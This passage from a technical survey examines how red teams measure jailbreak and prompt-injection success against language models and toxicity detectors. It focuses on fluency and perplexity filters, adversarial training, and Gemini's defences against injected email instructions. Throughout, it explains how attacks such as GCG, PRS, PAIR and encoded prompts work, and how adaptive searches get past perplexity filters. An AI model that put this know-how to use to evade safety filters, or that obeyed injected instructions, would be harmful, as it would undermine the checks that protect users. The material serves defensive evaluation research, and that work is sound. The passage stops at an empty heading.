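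*Unread or Unenforced?* tests whether a model can read a prompt by having it write out only the decoded text and comparing the result with the original request. Character similarity alone is a poor measure because prompts often share the same instructions, which a model can reproduce almost perfectly while missing the harmful part. The comparison also requires most of the meaningful words to match. A model may refuse to decode a harmful text even if it can read it, so it helps to include harmless texts of the same length.

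The main test also needs harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything in Base64 will look very safe if every Base64 prompt is harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same theme and compares the refusal rates. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful encoded prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, it is rejecting the encoding, and its refusals are weak evidence that it recognised the harm.

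The paper controls for the wording around the encoded text. Encoded prompts usually come inside a template that includes the name of the encoding and an instruction to work with it, and the template alone may change how often the model refuses. Each request therefore appears in plain text, in the template without the encoding, and in the template with it. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the encoding.

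Results need to be reported separately for each form of prompt, because the pooled success rate can stay the same even when a filter removes the most successful form. Suppose a team makes 800 attempts in plain English, 100 with misspelled prompts and 100 in Base64, which the model can't decode. If 5% of the plain English attempts succeed, 10% of the misspelled ones and none of the Base64 ones, the pooled success rate is 5%. If a fluency filter then removes all the misspelled and Base64 prompts, the rate is still 5%, although the misspelled prompts succeeded twice as often as the plain English ones.

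## Filtering a large attack set step by step and training on the result

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) filtered a large set of attacks on toxicity detectors, the classifiers that platforms use to flag abusive text. They reported how many examples each filter removed, which few projects do, and asked people whether the remaining examples were better, which is rarer still. They then trained detectors on filtered and unfiltered attacks, one of the few direct tests of how filtering affects training.

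Zhu and colleagues started with offensive tweets and toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (a collection called Jigsaw). They ran 25 attack programs against three small detectors of their own. The programs changed characters, replaced words with near-synonyms, or did both, until the detector classified the text as harmless. Some results were not attacks, because the changes had removed the insult and the detector had classified the text correctly. For example, one program changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks".

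Zhu and colleagues filtered the texts in four steps. They removed exact duplicates, then texts that failed the grammar checker LanguageTool, then texts that a classifier judged unnatural. Finally, they kept only the texts that a toxicity classifier and the language model Mistral 7B both classified as still toxic. Annotators rated random samples of 200 texts from the raw pool and from the output of each step. In the table, the share removed is a percentage of the texts that entered that step.

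| Stage | Texts left | Removed at this step (%) | Rated natural (%) | Rated toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 936,742 | – | 79.63 | 88.53 |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 49.3 | 81.63 | 88.78 |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 10.6 | 80.90 | 88.71 |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 5.5 | 85.25 | 87.97 |
| Toxicity check | 264,672 | 34.1 | 85.99 | 94.17 |

The filtering removed 72% of the pool but raised the share of natural text by only 6.4 percentage points. That gain could be due to chance, because a rate near 80% from 200 ratings has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

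### What each step achieved

Removing duplicates cut the pool by half without losing any distinct attacks. But it changes the attack success rate, because a text that several programs produced now counts only once.

The grammar checker removed 50,200 texts, and the naturalness rating fell slightly. If the ratings were exact, about 88% of the removed texts would have been natural. The samples are too small to support that figure, but there is no sign in them that the step helped. It probably couldn't have helped much, because the annotators' guidelines allow slang and internet language that breaks school grammar rules.

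The naturalness classifier removed the fewest texts and brought the largest gain in naturalness. Going by the ratings, nearly all of the 23,266 texts it removed were unnatural, but they made up only about 27% of the unnatural texts in the pool, and some 59,000 others passed. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score of 88.9% for this classifier. F1 combines precision, the share of passed texts that were natural, with recall, the share of natural texts that passed. If 80% of the test texts were natural, as in the raw pool, a classifier that passed everything would also score 88.9%. The toxicity classifier scored 93.8%, but about 88.5% of the raw texts were toxic, so passing everything would likewise score 93.9%. Both classifiers can tell texts that should pass from those that shouldn't to some extent, but F1 is the wrong measure of how well they do it.

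The naturalness classifier removed 32% of the texts made from tweets and about 2% of those made from Wikipedia comments. Texts made from tweets were 11% of those that reached this step and 66% of those it removed. The programs may have damaged short tweets more, or the classifier may rate ordinary Twitter writing as unnatural. Zhu and colleagues give no human ratings by source, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Running the classifier on the original tweets would have settled the question.

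The toxicity check was by far the most wasteful of the quality filters. The annotators found about 12% of the incoming texts non-toxic, or roughly 48,000, but the check removed 137,110. Even if it caught every non-toxic text, about 65% of what it removed was toxic, or over half after allowing for sampling error. The rating after the step suggests the share was closer to three quarters. One reason is that Mistral was right only 76% of the time, and a single wrong vote was enough to discard a text.

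A more serious problem with checking attacks this way is that it removes some of the most effective ones. The attacks are designed to make toxicity detectors classify toxic text as harmless, but any that also fool the two checkers are discarded. The remaining set will then favour attacks that other detectors can catch. Consistent with this, OpenAI's moderation service missed 24.10% of the original toxic Wikipedia comments but only 21.68% of the filtered attacks, so the attacks were easier for it to detect than ordinary abuse. This may be partly because the attack programs started only from comments that their own target had recognised as toxic.

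### Training on the filtered and unfiltered attacks

Zhu and colleagues trained two detectors, DistilBERT and detoxify, on about 1.48 million Jigsaw comments. They then repeated the training with attacks added, either the filtered set or a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered pool. Attack success is the share of filtered test attacks that the detector labeled harmless. The last column gives the share of harmless texts, altered to look toxic, that the detector wrongly flagged.

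| Detector | Attacks added | Attack success (%) | F1 on ordinary comments (%) | False alarms on altered harmless texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 74.99 | 81.38 | 56.38 |
| DistilBERT | Unfiltered | 16.55 | 79.24 | 76.31 |
| DistilBERT | Filtered | 14.58 | 80.41 | 75.05 |
| detoxify | None | 54.28 | 84.04 | 1.59 |
| detoxify | Unfiltered | 22.92 | 82.61 | 23.81 |
| detoxify | Filtered | 23.25 | 82.82 | 23.02 |

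Nearly all the gain in robustness came from adding attacks to the training data, whether or not they were filtered. For DistilBERT, training on a random, unfiltered sample cut the attack success rate by 58 points, and training on the filtered set cut it by 60. For detoxify, the filtered set did slightly worse than the random sample, although Zhu and colleagues write that it made both detectors more robust. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so a difference of two points or less could easily come from the random seed.

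The effect on accuracy for ordinary comments was also small. Training on unfiltered attacks lowered DistilBERT's F1 on these comments by 2.1 points, compared with 1.0 for filtered attacks. For detoxify, the drops were 1.4 and 1.2 points.

Training on attacks made both detectors flag more harmless text, and filtering hardly changed this. Adding altered harmless texts, correctly labelled, helped far more. When Zhu and colleagues repeated these texts often enough to balance the toxic attacks, the false alarm rate fell to 53.02% for DistilBERT and 3.97% for detoxify. The two detectors' rates may not be comparable. All of detoxify's rates are listed under Jigsaw in the results table, but they are multiples of 1/126, and 126 is the number of harmless test texts made from tweets.

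We can't conclude from this experiment that fluency filtering makes no difference to training, because the two training sets were too alike to test that. About 80% of the unfiltered texts were natural, compared with 86% of the filtered ones. The sets also differed in duplicates and wrongly labelled texts, so we could not have attributed even a clear difference in robustness to fluency. Both sets contained only typos and word swaps, with no optimised strings or encodings.

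The test set is a bigger limitation. The attack success rates come from texts that had passed all four filters, so they don't measure how a detector trained on filtered data handles the attacks that the filters discard. The filtered training set also resembled the test texts more closely, which favoured it, but its advantage was still at most two points. With very little extra work, Zhu and colleagues could have scored both detectors on their 271,805 unfiltered test attacks made from Wikipedia comments.

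They describe the test attacks as unseen. The texts were new to the detectors, but the same 25 programs produced both the training and test attacks, so the results don't measure how well the detectors handle new attack methods.

### Does protection carry over between forms of attack?

Dropping unreadable prompts from training data does little harm if a model that learns to resist readable attacks also resists unreadable ones. The early evidence on chat models concerns the reverse case, where a model is trained on gibberish attacks and tested on fluent ones. *HarmBench* (2024), the source of the request collection that Boreiko and colleagues translated, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG using a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each training step takes eight of them, improves them against the current model with five more steps of GCG, and trains the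 model to refuse them. The training also includes ordinary chat examples, which keep the model useful.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar chat training but not R2D2.

| Attack | What the prompt looks like | Zephyr 7B success (%) | R2D2 success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Request plus an optimised string | 69.4 | 6.3 |
| Plain request | Ordinary sentence | 67.8 | 15.0 |
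| Human-written jailbreaks | Fluent templates | 66.5 | 13.7 |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text evolved by a search program | 75.6 | 17.2 |
| PAIR | Request that a language model keeps rewriting | 59.1 | 47.8 |
| TAP | The same, with several lines of rewriting at once | 67.8 | 61.9 |

Training on gibberish with R2D2 made the model more resistant to plain requests and fluent templates, possibly because it taught the model to refuse the plain request inside each GCG prompt. Before this training, Zephyr complied with two thirds of the plain requests, so it had barely learned to refuse anything. *HarmBench* does not test whether the gibberish strings themselves mattered, because it has no model trained on the same requests without them.

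PAIR and TAP were much less affected. Both produce fluent prompts, but they also revise each prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers, and this may matter as much as their fluency. The 91% cut in GCG's success predicted very poorly how well the model would withstand PAIR and TAP. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several dissimilar attacks.

Even when every prompt is readable, training a model to refuse one generator's attacks can fail to protect it from another's. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack generators and trained a separate copy of Gemma to refuse each set. Their own retrained attacker, one of the six, succeeded 85% of the time against the original Gemma and between 81% and 92% of the time against the copies trained on other generators' prompts. It succeeded only 3.75% of the time against the copy trained on its own prompts,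 and no other generator succeeded against that copy more than 1.7% of the time.

One of the weaker training sets came from the same attacker before its retraining, when only about 12% of its prompts worked. Most of the set therefore taught the model to refuse prompts it already handled. This suggests that the attacks in a training set need to succeed as well as have the right form. A filter that removes 5% of the prompts could remove much of the useful training material if that 5% includes most of the successful attacks.

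Later work compares attack forms more directly, though not on chat models. *destroR* (2025) tested five attacks on Bangla text classifiers. Each attack succeeded least often after training on all five. Paraphrase attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 16.4% after training on paraphrases alone. The paper also reports that training on one attack lowers the success of others, but the size of that effect is unknown because the paper does not yet include matched results for models not trained on attacks.

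*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) has the best comparison. It studied Laya, a small model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options. Khan and P trained versions of Laya on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones, which were unchanged copies for the control version and copies with a particular kind of attack added for the others. They then tested every version on attacks that weren't in any version's training data. The sentence attacks are meant to make the model choose a particular option, while the Unicode attacks insert invisible or look-alike characters and succeed if they turn a right answer into a wrong one.

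| Added to the extra training examples | Change in success of new sentence attacks (points) | Change in success of new Unicode attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences ordering the model to pick an option | −30.0 | −2.2 |
| Typos, look-alike letters and invisible spaces | −4.5 | −3.7 |
| Harmless boilerplate | −15.8 | −1.8 |
| All of these, plus bare option names | −30.0 | −3.0 |

The control model's rates were about 34% for the sentences and 35% for the Unicode attacks. Training on readable sentences stopped almost all new attacks of that kind but did very little against Unicode attacks. Training on character noise didn't help much against either. Filtering the noisy examples out of this training set would have made almost no difference, but only because training on them hardly worked. The model still lost about a third of its right answers to Unicode attacks, so they belonged in the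 test regardless of their value in training.

Training with boilerplate notices about a mailing address, which contain no attack, nearly halved the success of the sentence attacks. Part of the benefit of attack training may therefore be that the model learns to ignore added text of any kind.

Khan and P used synthetic data and one training run per mixture. Laya writes no text, so a chat model could behave differently. Of the remedies they tried against the Unicode attacks, cleaning the text before it reached the model worked best. It cut the attacks' success rate against another version of Laya from 34.9% to 1.5%, although they wrote the cleaning program with these attacks in mind.

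### The missing two-by-two experiment

None of these experiments measures how a fluency filter affects a chat model's training. That would take a two-by-two design, with one model trained on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, and both tested on filtered and unfiltered attacks. Zhu and colleagues' DistilBERT results cover two of the four combinations, but the models were small detectors and the filter did more than remove unnatural text.

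| Training data | Success on filtered test attacks (%) | Success on unfiltered test attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 14.58 | Not measured |
| Unfiltered | 16.55 | Not measured |

The unfiltered test set contains the filtered one, so its success rate is a weighted average. If the filter discards a share *d* of the test attacks,

$$A_{\text{unfiltered}}=(1-d)\,A_{\text{kept}}+d\,A_{\text{discarded}}$$

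In an invented example, the filter discards 20% of the attacks. A model trained on the filtered data fails on 15% of the kept attacks and 60% of the discarded ones, while a model trained on the unfiltered data fails on 17% and 20%. The model trained on filtered data looks two points better on the filtered test, but on the unfiltered test it fails 24% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the other model. A team that ran only the filtered test would choose the wrong training set and have no way of noticing. The team should also report the failure rate on the discarded attacks separately.

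Several details decide whether the difference can be put down to the filter:

- **Only fluency should differ.** The team should remove duplicates and invalid prompts from both training sets before it applies the fluency filter to one of them. It should check that the filter really changed the share of unnatural text.
- **The two sets should be the same size.** A third model, trained on no attacks, gives the starting point. To learn what the filter costs in practice, the team can also train on the full unfiltered set, since a real filter leaves less data.
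- **The harmful requests in the test should be new.** The team should divide the requests between training and testing before it makes any variants. Otherwise a model may recognise a request it has already learned to refuse.
- **Some forms of attack should appear only in the test.** If Base64 is in the unfiltered training set, ROT13 or hexadecimal can show whether the protection extends to other encodings.
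- **The test needs harmless prompts in the same odd forms.** As with encoded prompts, they show whether the model has merely learned to refuse the form.

If the two models do equally well on the discarded attacks, filtering the training data did no measurable harm. If the model trained on unfiltered data does much better on the discarded attacks and about the same on readable ones, those attacks should stay in the training data. If it does better on the discarded attacks but worse on readable ones or on harmless prompts, the choice is harder and depends on which attacks the team most needs to stop.

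The experiment takes little compute with stored attacks, because each model only has to answer them. Searching for new GCG strings against every trained model takes much more. *MixAT* (2025), which also trains chat models against attacks, puts the time for 240 HarmBench requests at six days per model on one A100 graphics processor. Two training sets with three random seeds each would produce six models, so the search would take 36 days. *MixAT* used 40 requests, which would cut this to six days. But with 40 requests, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the test could miss a difference far larger than the two points between Zhu and colleagues' detectors.

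## Computing attack success with the filter on the data and on the model

One set of prompts and responses can give three different attack success rates. The team can leave the fluency filter out, apply it to the data, or put it in front of the model. Let *N* be the number of prompts and *S* the number that succeed against the model alone. If *N*ₖₑₚₜ of the prompts pass the filter, and *S*ₖₑₚₜ of those succeed, then

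$$A_{\text{unfiltered}}=\frac{S}{N},\qquad A_{\text{kept}}=\frac{S_{\text{kept}}}{N_{\text{kept}}},\qquad A_{\text{input}}=\frac{S_{\text{kept}}}{N}$$

A data filter removes rejected prompts from both the numerator and the denominator of the attack success rate, while an input filter only removes their successes from the numerator.

### A worked example

Suppose a red-team set has 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are fluent and 100 look like noise. The noise-like prompts work well against the model being tested.

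| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Successes | Prompts removed | Successes removed | Prompts left | Successes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like | 100 | 60 | 95 | 57 | 5 | 3 |
| Fluent | 900 | 45 | 100 | 5 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 195 | 62 | 805 | 43 |

Without a filter, the attack success rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%. With the filter on the data it is 43/805, or 5.3%, and with the filter on the model it is 43/1,000, or 4.3%.

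The 4.3% is the right figure for a product that includes the filter, as long as attackers send prompts like these. The 5.3% is the model's failure rate on prompts that the filter lets through. If the developer releases the model without the filter, it still fails on 10.5% of the full set, because removing prompts from the set doesn't change the model. A report that gave only the 5.3% would leave out 62 of the 105 known failures.

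Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the harmful requests, the attacker's methods and the system under attack. A data filter changes the attacks and an input filter changes the system, so the three figures estimate three different probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of comparison to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. More data would make both survival rates more precise but would not make the comparison fair.

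The figures are related in two useful ways. If *d* is the share of prompts that the filter rejects, and *b* is the share of successful attacks that it rejects, then

$$A_{\text{input}}=(1-d)\,A_{\text{kept}}=(1-b)\,A_{\text{unfiltered}}$$

In the example, *d* is 19.5% and *b* is 62/105, or 59%. Both versions give 4.3%. An input filter can therefore never raise the success rate on a fixed set of responses, while a data filter can. Suppose the 100 noise-like prompts were in an encoding that the model couldn't decode, so that none succeeded, and the filter removed exactly those. The rate would be 4.5% with no filter or with an input filter, but 5% with a data filter, so the model would look slightly worse because the team had removed its easiest tests.

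Confusing the two filters can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* makes this mistake. Its milder cut-off left 424 GCG prompts, of which 140 succeeded, and its stricter one left 213, of which 61 succeeded. The success rate among the remaining prompts fell only slightly, from 33.0% to 28.6%, but the number of successful attacks fell by 56%. If there were originally 1,040 GCG prompts, which fits the totals after the stricter cut, the success rate across all of them with an input filter was 13.5% at the milder cut-off and 5.9% at the stricter one.

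### Counting requests instead of prompts

Many teams count a harmful request as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover 100 requests, each in one noise-like version and nine fluent ones. The noise-like versions succeed on 60 requests. If the 45 fluent successes are spread over 30 requests, and 20 of those are among the 60, then 70 requests count as achieved.

If, after filtering, the 40 remaining fluent successes fall on 28 requests and the three remaining noise-like successes add two more, the rate drops from 70% to 30%. If every request still has at least one prompt, the rate is the same whether the filter is on the data or on the model, because the denominator is 100 requests either way.

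The two filters can give different results when a request loses all its prompts. With an input filter, the request still counts as one the attacker failed to achieve. With a data filter, a script that groups the surviving prompts by request may drop it without anyone noticing. If the script dropped 20 requests that the attacker had failed to achieve, the rate would be 30/80, or 37.5%, instead of 30%. The rule that removing prompts can't raise this kind of rate holds only if the team divides by the original number of requests.

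A data filter also lowers the attack success rate because it leaves fewer attempts per request. If each fluent prompt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of nine attempts succeeds 37% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 34% of the time. Removing one fluent prompt per request therefore lowers the rate by three points, even if that prompt was no better than the rest. To isolate the effect of fluency, a team can replace each removed prompt with a fluent one or compare requests at the same number of attempts.

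Some attack programs collect many responses and use a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge, a method that Chouldechova and colleagues call Top-1. To test an input filter with this method, the team has to apply the filter before the program picks a response. If the filter runs afterward and blocks the prompt behind the chosen response, the team will record a failure even when a real attacker would have succeeded with another prompt that passed the filter.

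### The perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues

The perplexity tests by Jain and colleagues date from 2023 and used small open models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But people still cite them as evidence that unreadable attacks are easy to stop, and how well they support that claim depends on the details of the tests.

Jain and colleagues tested five chat models, using each model to compute perplexity for its own filter. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in AdvBench. The plain filter measured perplexity over the whole prompt, and the windowed filter measured it over ten-token stretches. They then attached GCG strings to the requests. They had optimised these strings jointly on Vicuna and Guanaco, which helps explain why the strings worked poorly on two of the other models. For ordinary prompts, they used AlpacaEval, a set of everyday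 instructions.

| Model | GCG success without a filter (%) | GCG prompts that pass the plain filter (%) | Ordinary prompts that pass the plain filter (%) | Ordinary prompts that pass the windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 0 | 88.94 | 85.22 |
| Falcon | 70 | 0 | 97.27 | 96.15 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 0 | 94.29 | 83.85 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 1 | 95.65 | 97.52 |
| MPT | 12 | 0 | 92.42 | 92.92 |
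| Average | – | – | 93.71 | 91.13 |

No GCG prompt passed the windowed filter on any model. On Vicuna, the success rate of GCG prompts was 79% without a filter and zero with the filter on the model's input. Filtering the dataset instead leaves the success rate undefined, because no GCG prompts remain. If a team applied this filter to a mixed dataset, the resulting success rate would contain no information about GCG.

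Even if the filter stops every GCG prompt, the attacker can still send the plain request, which this threshold always lets through. Vicuna answered 5% of the plain requests and Guanaco 31%. Falcon answered 78%, more than the 70% it answered with GCG strings attached, so the filter would have given Falcon no real protection. Some of these answers may have been harmless, since Jain and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained none of 29 stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "illegal".

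If one in 10,000 messages to a service is an optimised attack, the plain filter would wrongly flag about 629 messages for every attack, given its average false-alarm rate of 6.29%.

Jain and colleagues also tried to get past their own filters, but these attempts were weak. They tried several weights for the perplexity term in GCG's loss. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the strings passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. At higher weights the attack did worse than sending the plain request. They then tried shorter strings at the same weight:

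| Length of the string | Success without a filter (%) | Strings that pass the windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 |

Computing the success rate with the filter on requires the share of strings that both pass and succeed, which these columns don't give. For ten-token strings, that share could be anywhere from zero to 32%. It would be about 17% if passing and succeeding were independent, but they may well conflict, because the loss trades one against the other. Even 17% would be far above the near-zero pass rates in the main results.

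The poor results also depend on the search algorithm. Jain and colleagues used GCG with changes to its loss and string length, and they warned that text optimisers might improve quickly. Later attacks have got past such filters.

They advised against discarding the prompts that a filter flags, because a service can't refuse nearly one honest query in ten. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to help find malicious users. One defence they tested was paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the prompt before the target model receives it. This cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain requests. Paraphrasing every prompt made the models' answers 10% to 15% worse, which is a good reason to paraphrase only the flagged ones.

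A system that paraphrases flagged prompts needs a slightly different calculation, because some flagged attacks may still succeed. The team has to run the reworded prompts on the model and add any successes to those that passed:

$$A_{\text{rerouted}}=\frac{S_{\text{kept}}+S_{\text{flagged, after rewording}}}{N}$$

If six of the 195 flagged prompts in the worked example still succeeded after rewording, the attack success rate would be 49/1,000, or 4.9%. That is slightly worse than the 4.3% for blocking all 195, but honest users whose messages the filter flagged by mistake would still get an answer.

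### Google's test on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar invitation that an AI assistant fetches. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful if Gemini called a function that sent the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. A program can easily check whether the function call contains the number, so rambling replies aren't mistaken for successes.

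Three programs generated the attacks. Actor-Critic and TAP use language models to draft and revise the hidden instructions, so their attacks are readable. Beam Search starts with a plain instruction and adds random tokens, keeping those that make the function call more likely, so its attacks end in gibberish. The filter scored only the fetched text, so the user's conversation couldn't make a strange passage seem more fluent.

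In early tests on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails. The filter caught 68.75% of the Beam Search attacks on the Pro model and 75% on the smaller Flash model, but it caught no Actor-Critic attacks on either model and no TAP attacks on Pro. The Beam Search rates may be imprecise, because 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16 and each attack program seems to have produced few texts. In a separate comparison of window lengths, a 20-token window worked best. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 90.5% of attacks, a figure that matches 19 out of 21.

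They then tried the filter on Gemini 2.0, using attacks that the programs had developed without the filter. This time they counted an attack as a success only if it worked and the filter missed it.

| Attack | What the text looks like | Success without a filter (%) | Success with the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | Readable | 96.8 | 65.4 |
| Beam Search | Readable, then gibberish | 98.6 | 97.8 |
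| TAP | Readable | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The filter caught about 70% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 but lowered their success on Gemini 2.0 by less than a percentage point. The model and the task had changed, but the way success was counted probably explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best text from each program, chosen with the filter on. The same text gets the same perplexity every time, so an attacker needs only one effective text that passes. A filter that catches 15 out of 16 texts may therefore provide almost no protection if the remaining one works on nearly every user.

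Actor-Critic's success fell by 31 points even though its texts are readable. The filter may have removed the most successful of them, or the two figures may come from separate runs of the program. We can't tell without the success rate and perplexity of each text.

A detection rate can also mislead because it usually includes attacks that would have failed anyway. For some of their other defences, Shi and colleagues also measured the rate among attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check for injected instructions itself, it flagged 65.1% of all Actor-Critic attacks but 96% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Only the 96% can be used as *b* in the formula above. For the perplexity filter they give only the overall detection rate, which isn't enough to work out how far the filter would have lowered attack success on Gemini 1.5.

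Shi and colleagues chose the false-positive rate of 1%, which they already consider high. The harmless texts in their Gemini 1.5 tests were 1,000 spam emails. They expect more false positives on code, links and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity, but they didn't measure how many more. The concern is realistic, because Alon and Kamfonas found mathematics and code among their highest-scoring ordinary prompts. An assistant that mostly reads code would need a threshold based on code.

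### Comparing results before and after filtering

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) put a perplexity filter in front of 13 open models and counted a request as a success if any of eight strings added to it worked. The filter cut success from 64.7% to 1.0% for GCG strings, but only from 76.9% to 76.0% for strings that looked like ordinary text.

This comparison is informative only if nothing changes except the filter. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a windowed perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, using six open models and five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful attacks.

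The attack success rate was 13.33% without the filter and 11.53% with it, even though the filter blocked nothing. The rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, and the rate for Google's Gemma 4 rose from zero to 5%. Pratap and colleagues list Gemma's result among the cases where a defence made a model less safe. A filter that lets every prompt through unchanged can't make a model less safe, so the difference must come from new responses, new verdicts from the judge or some other change in the set-up. Phi-4's drop is too large to be ordinary sampling error.

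When the prompts are fixed, the team can easily avoid this problem by running every prompt on the unfiltered model, judging each response once, and storing the verdict next to the filter's decision. All three figures then come from the same table, so any difference between them comes from the filter. The team can also try another threshold without running the model again. If it deletes the rejected prompts before running them, it can compute only the success rate among the prompts that passed.

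### When no prompt causes a severe failure

A team may care most about severe failures, such as a response with usable instructions for a weapon. Suppose none of the 43 successes among the 805 surviving prompts was severe. This doesn't show that the true rate is zero, but it does put a limit on it. If each prompt has an independent probability *p* of causing a severe failure, the chance of seeing none in 805 prompts is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

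$$(1-p)^{805}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/805}\approx 0.0037$$

The upper bound is about 0.37%, or roughly three divided by the number of prompts. This one-sided bound is appropriate when the only concern is that the rate might be higher. The two-sided version replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 0.46%. Pratap and colleagues use the two-sided version for unanimous results in a different setting.

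The bound covers only the kind of prompt that passes the filter. If the team deleted the other 195 prompts without running them, it has no evidence about how often they cause severe failures, and all of them might. The upper bound for the original mixture of prompts would then be about 19.8%, nearly all of it from the deleted prompts. If the team ran a random sample of 100 deleted prompts and found no severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate among deleted prompts would fall from 100% to about 3%.

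Five noise-like prompts passed the filter, but they are too few to help. Finding no severe failures among five prompts gives an upper bound of 45% on the severe failure rate, and these five are probably not typical of noise-like prompts, since they looked fluent enough to pass.

If the filter is part of the product, all 1,000 prompts count as tests of the product, including the 195 that the filter blocks. With no severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 0.30%. This bound applies only to attackers who draw their prompts from the same mixture, which an attacker who knows about the filter won't do.

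The bound may also be too low because the judge can miss severe failures. If it detects only half of them, the true rate could be about 0.74%, twice the bound.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet, because red-team prompts are often variants of the same few requests or templates. If the 805 prompts came from 100 requests, and all versions of a request succeeded or failed together, the team would effectively have 100 tests and an upper bound of 3%. The results of Pratap and colleagues have the same limitation. If their 3,000 records were independent, finding no flags would mean that the filter flags at most 0.1% of such jailbreaks. But the records contain only 100 different prompts, so the bound is closer to 3%.

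## Repeating the attack search under the fluency limit

The success rates so far are for a fixed set of prompts. The team only counts which of those prompts pass the filter, wherever it places the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a new prompt that passes it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

Results on old prompts are a poor guide to what a search under the fluency limit would find. GCG's loss doesn't include fluency, so a search without the limit isn't steered toward strings that would pass a fluency filter. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If a filter rejected all but one in 10³⁰ of them, about 10⁶⁰ would still pass, and the team can't learn whether any of those work by filtering the old prompts.

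On a filtered fixed set, a request counts as broken if one of the stored prompts passes the filter and succeeds. When the search is repeated under the fluency limit, a request counts as broken if the attack program can find any prompt that meets the limit and succeeds. Even the repeated search gives only a minimum count of breakable requests, since a better program might break more.

### Five attack methods under one limit

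Boreiko and colleagues measured both figures with their word-pair filter. They set its cut-off at 38,276 so that 99.9% of eight-token windows from ordinary text would pass. They ran five attack methods on the 300 HarmBench requests against ten open models, all with a system prompt that stresses safety. They then applied the filter to the resulting prompts, and ran all five methods again with the search restricted to prompts that pass the filter.

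GCG and PRS do not optimize for fluency. PRS places the request in a ready-made template and improves a 25-token string by random changes. The other three methods, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, are designed to produce natural text. BEAST does this by extending the request with tokens drawn from the target model's own predictions. The table gives average success over the ten models.

| Method | Original search, no filter (%) | Same prompts after filtering (%) | New search under the limit (%) |
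|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(Boreiko and colleagues print GCG's filtered average as 0.09, but the ten figures behind it average 0.009, so the table gives 1%.)

A team that filtered the old prompts would rank AutoDAN first and PRS last. After a new search under the same limit, PRS is far ahead and GCG is second. The filtered set also understates the risk, because its best method succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 82% for the best method after a new search.

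The ranking of the models changes too. The next table takes the most successful of the five methods for each model.

| Model | Best method on filtered old prompts (%) | Best method after a new search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 96 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 45 |
| Vicuna 13B | 42 | 95 |

On the filtered prompts, Llama 2 13B looks like the safest of the ten models and Gemma 7B looks several times worse. After a new search under the fluency limit, Gemma is the most robust and Llama 2 13B fails on nine requests in ten. Gemma's lead may be partly an artefact of the search. PRS tries to make the model begin its reply compliantly, and Boreiko and colleagues observed that Gemma often did so and then refused. A search with a different goal might have been more successful against it.

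The lowest figures in these tables are also uncertain. When Boreiko and colleagues compared their judge with 2,000 responses they labelled by hand, it wrongly marked 4% of the failures as successes. The true rate behind a reported 3% or 5% could therefore be close to zero, but the judge's mistakes can't explain a change from 0% to 82%.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* ranks attack methods by the success of the prompts left after filtering, an approach these results give reason to distrust. Among the prompts that pass its stricter cut-off, its own method, REFDIV, has the highest success ratio (42.7%) and GCG the lowest. The paper concludes that REFDIV is more robust to perplexity filters. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it because nobody reran GCG under the limit.

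### What the 82% includes

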